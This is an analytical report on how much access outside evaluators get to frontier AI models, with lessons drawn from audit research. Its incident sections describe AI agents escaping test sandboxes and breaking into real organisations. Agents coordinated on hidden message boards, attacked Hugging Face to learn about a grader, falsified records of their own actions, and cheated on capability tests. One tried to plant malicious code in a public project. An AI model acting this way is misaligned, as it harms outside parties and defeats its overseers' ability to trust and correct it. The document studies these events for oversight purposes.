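Developers can redact documents instead of excluding evaluators from them. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted sabotage risk report, and METR judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons for them were convincing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

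Redaction did limit how precisely METR could state its estimates in its November study of Anthropic's pace, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was then preparing for what might be the largest share offering in history, so rival laboratories were not its only concern. If Anthropic had refused the study, readers would have had no outside estimate.

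### Tests that cause harm

Developers gained a stronger reason for caution in the summer of 2026, when outside tests of hacking ability reached real organisations. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular ran such tests for several developers in an environment that was meant to be sealed but had been left connected to the internet by a misconfiguration. Some models then attacked real systems, in most cases mistaking them for part of the exercise.

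Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July. Neither of the two organisations that it managed to reach had noticed anything. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents from tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

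UK AISI also had an accident that July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity went on for about three days before UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic. They then shut everything down within an hour.

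Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, including those it ran itself. Outside evaluators had to wait longer than Anthropic's own staff to resume testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the internal pause as brief and reports that external tests had resumed by 31 August, less than six weeks after they stopped. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. No outsider could have tested the model's hacking ability for at least part of the weeks before release, and this may have contributed to UK AISI's absence. The halt wouldn't explain why, as the institute's director understood it, no organisation outside the United States had the model at all.

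A developer can build a serious argument on these events. Outside cyber testers need the model with its safeguards lowered. They run it thousands of times on equipment the developer doesn't control, and the developer shares the blame if the model attacks someone. Anthropic admitted that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Irregular also wasn't especially open about the extent of the problem. In August it declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

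Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm waited to publish its account until its clients had made their disclosures. Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the three incidents came from three different scenarios. The open connection, at least, must have affected more than one scenario.

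However, moving all the tests in-house would not have prevented the best-known accident of that summer. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that OpenAI's models escaped from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic also found that models had exploited faults in its own test environments, although none of these faults led to a break-in elsewhere.

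The developers also contributed to the accidents involving outside evaluators. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Anthropic's own instructions said that the model had no internet access. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. Developers probably set that deadline, and if so, they helped create the conditions for the mistake. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but with thousands of simulations for each model, an accident that rare could still happen every few releases.

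Anthropic chose a milder measure than ending outside tests. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because models tend to look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones are blocked.
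- The instructions state what the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside tests and said it wanted to preserve independent evaluation. SC Media's commentary proposes that contracts also give developers the right to ask, months later, whether any of their test runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. With that right, Irregular's other clients would not have had to wait for its investigation in the same way.

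The remaining disagreement is about realism. Lahav and UK AISI both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to measure hacking ability, since real attackers are online. A sealed test could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that strays. The trade-off is hard, but it applies to any tester, inside or outside the company.

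### National security

If a new model can find flaws in government networks, the government will want to repair them before anyone else learns what to look for. The White House asked that American testers go first for this reason. Each additional institution that holds the model without its safeguards is also another place someone might steal it from. Governments also have knowledge that private evaluators lack. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise to test their own models.

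UK AISI's accident somewhat strengthens the American case. About two months before the request became public, a foreign government's testers let an American model act on the live internet with its filters off, and the model targeted real people. Whether this influenced the White House is unknown, but a cautious official could reasonably have wanted better controls before the next such test.

But an ally's tests also help the country that built the model. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single way around the safeguards that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. American companies and agencies were as exposed to that weakness as British ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI also found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks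 from start to finish. UK AISI concluded that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models. A developer can't easily establish this alone, because it would need early access to its competitors' models.

CAISI could make the same comparison, so a second government tester would add less. A second tester would still be useful, because two teams rarely try the same attacks and CAISI was not publishing its findings.

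The security argument is therefore a much stronger reason to delay third-party evaluators' access than to remove it. A delay with a fixed end date would address the concern, and joint testing would shorten the wait further. Some models may need a longer delay, for example one that exposes a flaw in critical systems that nobody can repair quickly. That would justify an exception for that model, with the reason recorded, but hardly a standing rule for every new one.

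### Speed

Evaluators often want 20 business days, which is long by industry standards. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so a test of that length on Opus 5.5 would have had to begin before Mythos 5.1 was released. A company that waits while its rivals don't may lose customers, and therefore some of its influence over how the industry behaves. If it is the most careful of these companies, everyone else also has some reason to regret the delay.

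Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. That is well short of 20 days, and he expects this to get worse.

Waiting for outside testing probably sets a developer back less than one in a hurry would think. Four weeks of testing delays each launch by up to four weeks, but the delays don't accumulate across models, because the developer can train a new model while evaluators examine the last one. This assumes there are enough evaluators to meet demand.

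Anthropic has also shown that it can absorb interruptions of this size. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month to repair them, and in the summer it paused the riskier ones for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. A company can plan around an interruption it chooses, which makes it less disruptive than holding back a finished product. Even so, Anthropic kept launching models faster than most outsiders could follow.

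METR's reviews show the problem with late findings more clearly than any accident does. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to leave time for precautions, and this one came sixteen weeks after 15 July. No harm seems to have followed, but that was because the risk was low, which nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed in July.

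Developers could also conclude from the same reviews that some of the best outside work will always arrive after a launch. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied the data for METR's related study over about 11 weeks, and no company will hold back every model for that long. Standing access would help, because an evaluator who already knows the company's systems doesn't have to start from nothing with each model. A developer could also offer early checkpoints, or release a model to a limited group while a longer test continues.

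The argument from speed is weakest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot restrict access if someone finds a problem after release, as it could with a model kept on its own servers.

### Low value

People who work on evaluations make the best arguments against relying on them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results are informative much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that tools and multiple agents add more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching.

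A model can distort its score by refusing tasks, exploiting scoring flaws or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also warns that a model may have seen the answers in training or be able to look them up, and that the task may be broken or unsolvable.

The task in UK AISI's July accident was close to broken. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. Evidently, even a strong public institute with years of practice can make such mistakes. OpenAI also says its advice doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is a large part of what embedded evaluators are now trying to do.

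Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A developer could fairly argue that a hurried test by an inexperienced group does little except add false reassurance to the system card, which is worse than adding none.

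But this argument also applies to developers' own tests, which rely on much the same science. If the results are too weak to be worth an outsider's time, they are also too weak to support the developer's decision to release the model. The doubters themselves don't claim the results are that weak. Mallen thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce calls evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

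Some of the most useful outside work doesn't depend on a score. METR objected that Anthropic relied too heavily on a survey in the February risk report, and a careful reader can make that kind of objection without running the model. Refusing evaluators access would also worsen the shortage of evaluators, because it is hard to become good at examining unreleased models without access to any.

The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position, supporting outside assessment "where appropriate" to complement internal work, not replace it. It suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. It considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches such a threshold, or when the developer is using a new kind of safeguard. This is a sensible way to use evaluators' scarce time.

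But the developer decides how far its model is from the threshold. In its November review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about this kind of judgement. A developer that skips outside assessment because it judges its model to be well short of the threshold is relying on the judgement that most needs a second opinion. A fixed rule would avoid this, such as one requiring a short outside check of the threshold decision for every frontier model and a deeper assessment for any that came close.

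| Reason | Best evidence for it | Weakest point | Milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | METR held non-public information from four rival developers; attackers tried to reach its internal data | No leak by an evaluator seems to be on record; testing a finished model exposes little | Company hardware, separate teams, and redactions that the evaluator can disclose and judge |
| Tests that cause harm | Models reached real organisations in Irregular's tests and took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 UK AISI runs | The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test; time pressure contributed to Irregular's error | A temporary halt, then sealed environments, live monitoring and a right to check past runs |
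| National security | A foreign institute's test of an American model got out of hand; governments hold classified knowledge | It supports first sight, not sole sight; UK AISI found a flaw that affected Americans too | A head start with a fixed end date, or joint testing |
| Speed | Twenty business days is longer than the gap between two Anthropic releases | Anthropic absorbed interruptions of several weeks; METR's doubts about the July models came in November | Standing access, early checkpoints, limited release while tests continue |
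| Low value | Evaluators doubt that results hold outside the test; few groups can do the work well | The same limits apply to developers' own tests | Depth of assessment matched to risk by a rule set in advance, with limits stated |

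## What evaluators found when they were let in

Whether a developer has good enough reasons to remove an evaluator depends partly on what the evaluator would have contributed. The best guide to that is what evaluators have found when developers let them in. Most of the detailed accounts come from 2026 and concern OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.) OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

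OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal system for installing software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

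The investigators traced the attack to broken tasks. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the hidden data without hacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

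The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a human, but none that did.

OpenAI originally planned for the outside investigators to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million message board entries, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

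OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. They took a random sample of 100 messages, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and the share rose to just over 90%.

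These visits are about as close as the public record comes to an experiment in narrowing an evaluation, because the same evaluators worked on the same questions with three different amounts of time and data. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small-scale tests. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they could have concluded little with confidence and would not have known about the falsification. The effect of the extra days is hard to separate from that of the extra data, and OpenAI's own understanding was also improving over those weeks. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work when it could have published after the first visit.

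The six days were still very short for this much material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable". One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

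The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help establish what had happened, although it had also taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They checked what they could by hand, and Wijk and colleagues say an investigation this fast would have been impossible without AI help. The main outline is probably sound, because it rests on many messages the investigators could trace to their writers. Individual anecdotes and estimates of how common a behaviour was deserve more caution.

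### What the investigation left out

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

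At OpenAI, the investigators could do neither with the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
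- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate

The first omission is probably the most serious. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigators could not follow this up. They can explain what the agents were trying to achieve in July, but not why OpenAI's training produced agents that would go to such lengths. A developer needs to understand that cause to prevent the same behaviour in its next model.

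OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This disclosure is an improvement on METR's GPT-5 evaluation, where an employee listed the removals after a reader asked.

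Readers cannot check how the authors' own caution influenced what they wrote. OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the authors changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they were aware while working that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims.

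If anything, the admission makes the factual findings more credible, because they embarrass OpenAI and were published anyway. But it gives more reason to discount the report's tone, including its praise for the exercise as an "excellent precedent". Readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if the authors had not hoped to be invited back.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation produced three very different estimates of the model's ability. Each is a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

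| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a legitimate success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some attempts, the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or find the expected answer. METR had seen the same problem with GPT-5.4, and its estimate for that model fell by about half when reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result varied more than twentyfold depending on how such successes were counted.

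None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

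METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A developer in a hurry could have printed only 11.3 hours in a system card, and it would have looked like an ordinary result. By publishing all three, METR showed readers that the measure no longer worked for this model, which was probably more useful than a single number. But the evaluation did little to establish how capable the model was.

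Later evidence weakens METR's reassurance that OpenAI was catching its model's misbehaviour. According to Wijk and colleagues, on 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the internal system that other agents later used as a message board. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of the system caused an outage.

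It would be unfair to say that METR missed the warning signs, because most of the agents ran on a model it had not been asked to evaluate. It is unclear how much OpenAI itself had detected by June. The July attack also depended on hundreds of agents finding each other, which an ordinary pre-release test of one model's ability to do software tasks could hardly have revealed.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

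In a risk report, Anthropic argues, with evidence, that the danger from its models is low. The first outside review of such a report, published in October 2025, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the outside and internal reviewers endorsed the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments, and that the company revised its threat models as a result.

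METR followed the same approach with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version of its sabotage risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but said further analysis would improve it in places. Anthropic then sent a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers could see what its comments had changed, and said it expected the public report to be updated to match.

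The sharpest disagreement came in METR's next review, of the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability available was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

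Five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that the follow-ups could have pushed people towards reassuring answers, since Anthropic followed up only with those who had implied a higher risk. It saw no sign that anyone had felt strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

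METR also had a broader objection to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR argued that AI could speed up research enormously even without full automation. For example, it could write all the code and run and analyse every experiment while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report. It had made its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

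METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. By the end, it expected Anthropic to make two small corrections, clarifying that one person had not answered and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument in its updated review, and advised using a larger sample, finer-grained answers and more neutral wording next time. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under the pilot's terms, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

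METR did not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but SecureBio carried out a pilot review of Anthropic's case in those sections. SecureBio says it keeps control of the methods, analysis and write-up in its public assessments. This kind of review can test whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, but it is a poor way to find something the developer doesn't know or doesn't mention. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, which the company disclosed in its August report. The gap must have opened by September 2025, well before Anthropic wrote the February report. Someone who could inspect the filters in operation would have had a better chance of noticing the gap than someone who read the report's description of them.

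The reviews have also been arriving later. METR's first review appeared on the same day as Anthropic's pilot report. Its two reviews of the August 2026 report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report was published.

### How much was new to the developers

An outside finding is most valuable to a developer when its own staff had missed the problem. Two reviews of the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company come closest to showing that outsiders found such problems. METR announced in its *Updates* in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and had discovered "several novel vulnerabilities". The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026 also found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the reviewers did not verify the fixes.

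Elsewhere, it is harder to separate what outsiders discovered from what the company knew or would have learned anyway.

| Study | Did the developer already know? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | It knew of the attack and was investigating in parallel | OpenAI collected fuller data and used the findings in its own report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | In part, since OpenAI shared incidents of its own | METR reports no change by OpenAI |
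| Monitoring reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI | Apparently not, since METR calls the weaknesses novel | OpenAI reported fixes; METR's short notice on Anthropic mentions none |
| Pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Some doubts also came from its internal reviewers | Anthropic revised its threat models |
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, 2026 | It held the survey answers but miscounted one | METR expected two corrections to the wording |

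No entry in the table shows an outside evaluator stopping or delaying a release. The clearest effects are better data, repairs and more accurate documents. Counting only changed decisions would leave out the benefit to public readers, who gained more than the developers did. Without these studies, readers would have had only the companies' own accounts of the same events and models.

These cases probably give a distorted estimate of what is lost when evaluators are removed. A developer that invites METR in is likely to be more careful than one that refuses, so an evaluator might find more serious problems at the company that kept it out, and the cases would understate the loss. But evaluators also have more reason to write at length about a dramatic attack than about a test that found nothing, which would overstate it. The companies concerned reviewed most of the published work, and outsiders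 can't tell what else the private versions contain.

No one knows what the developers' own teams would have found later, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got onto the open internet during a test and accessed other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the incident itself, but only in August, about six months after releasing the model. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts might have found it before the launch, or might have missed it, as Irregular apparently missed the incidents in its own tests until Anthropic searched for them.

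## Experiments on auditors and on access

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators extra days and extra data at the same time, so nobody can tell which helped more. Experiments can separate the effects of changes like these. Researchers in pollution control and accounting have tested whether auditors report differently when the audited company chooses and pays them. Other researchers have planted faults in AI models and recorded how often investigators with different tools found them.

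### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

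The sample was all 473 plants that owed such an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
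- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that were at 75% to 100% of the legal limit.

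| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particle limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but the gap in the table's second row shows that some remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer legal readings at the plants where they had been assigned at random. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

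Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. The effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, so its size is less certain than its direction.

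The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or the bonus. Reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, presumably because they realised they might be checked again. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much alone, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. Central payment without random assignment would have left plants free to look for a lenient auditor. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect an 80% improvement from copying only the central pool for AI.

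The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same firm reports differently when its client can't choose it and someone repeats its work. AI developers still decide which evaluators to invite back, a choice that random assignment took away from the plants in Gujarat. But METR takes no fee, and there is no evidence that METR or Apollo invents results, as some of the Gujarat auditors evidently did.

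Back-checks would be harder to use for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where a second team could take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Two honest teams can examine the same AI model and disagree, and METR alone produced three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. A second team could still rerun a test on the same checkpoint or reread a sample of transcripts. It could do much less to check a verdict that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", because no instrument measures that risk.

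Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, all certified for the same work. Frontier AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities, so random assignment might send a biology group to look for deception. The plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could punish them, whereas CAISI cannot stop a release. The experiment provides the least evidence about outright refusal, because the law required every plant in the sample to have an audit, on pain of closure, though around 30% filed no report in a given year.

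### Companies that change auditors

A company that chooses its auditor can also replace one that is about to give it a bad report. Accountants call this opinion shopping. It is hard to detect because nobody sees the opinion the old auditor would have given. Comparing opinions before and after the change doesn't solve the problem, because a company in trouble is more likely both to change auditors and to get a bad opinion from the new one.

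Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by estimating each British company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it changed. He found that companies tended to choose the option that made an unfavourable opinion less likely. Under this method, keeping a lenient auditor can also count as opinion-shopping.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the idea to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because by then managers could guess what the auditor would write. An earlier paper on British companies, *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998), found that new auditors were less well informed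 than the ones they replaced, which made their reports less accurate.

These are statistical estimates of motive, and a change that avoids a bad opinion may be innocent, since the old auditor may have been too pessimistic. Although some opinion shopping is probably harmless, a good deal of it does harm. According to *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019), American companies that avoided a warning by moving to another office of the same audit firm tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of companies that tried and failed to do so. But research summarised by the American Accounting Association links opinion shopping to more misstatements in company accounts. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* reports that after a change of auditor, companies more often revised their accounting estimates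 in ways that raised their income, and that those companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

An AI developer has fewer evaluators to choose from than a company has auditors, which may make it harder to find a lenient one. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* finds that companies shop for favourable opinions on their internal controls mainly where auditors compete hard for clients. But a developer can usually do without an evaluator, so a shortage of lenient ones offers little protection.

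A developer might also keep the evaluator but influence who does the work. Chen, Peng and colleagues found in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* that companies in China, where audit reports name the partner in charge, got better opinions by influencing their audit firm's decision to switch that partner. This makes OpenAI's reported power to approve individual members of its assessors' teams look more important, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has used that power to get a softer report.

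Nobody could repeat Lennox's study with frontier AI developers today. It requires many companies, published audit opinions and a record of who changed auditors and when. There are only a few frontier developers, and METR's agreement for the Frontier Risk Report let any of them leave without a public record.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor's report can favour the client even when nobody lies or loses a contract. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. Half the auditors read that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

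The difference is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). When the auditors worked out the right accounting themselves, those hired by the company again favoured it more, but not significantly. But these auditors had nothing to gain from pleasing an imaginary client and good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its collapse, and the title of their consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

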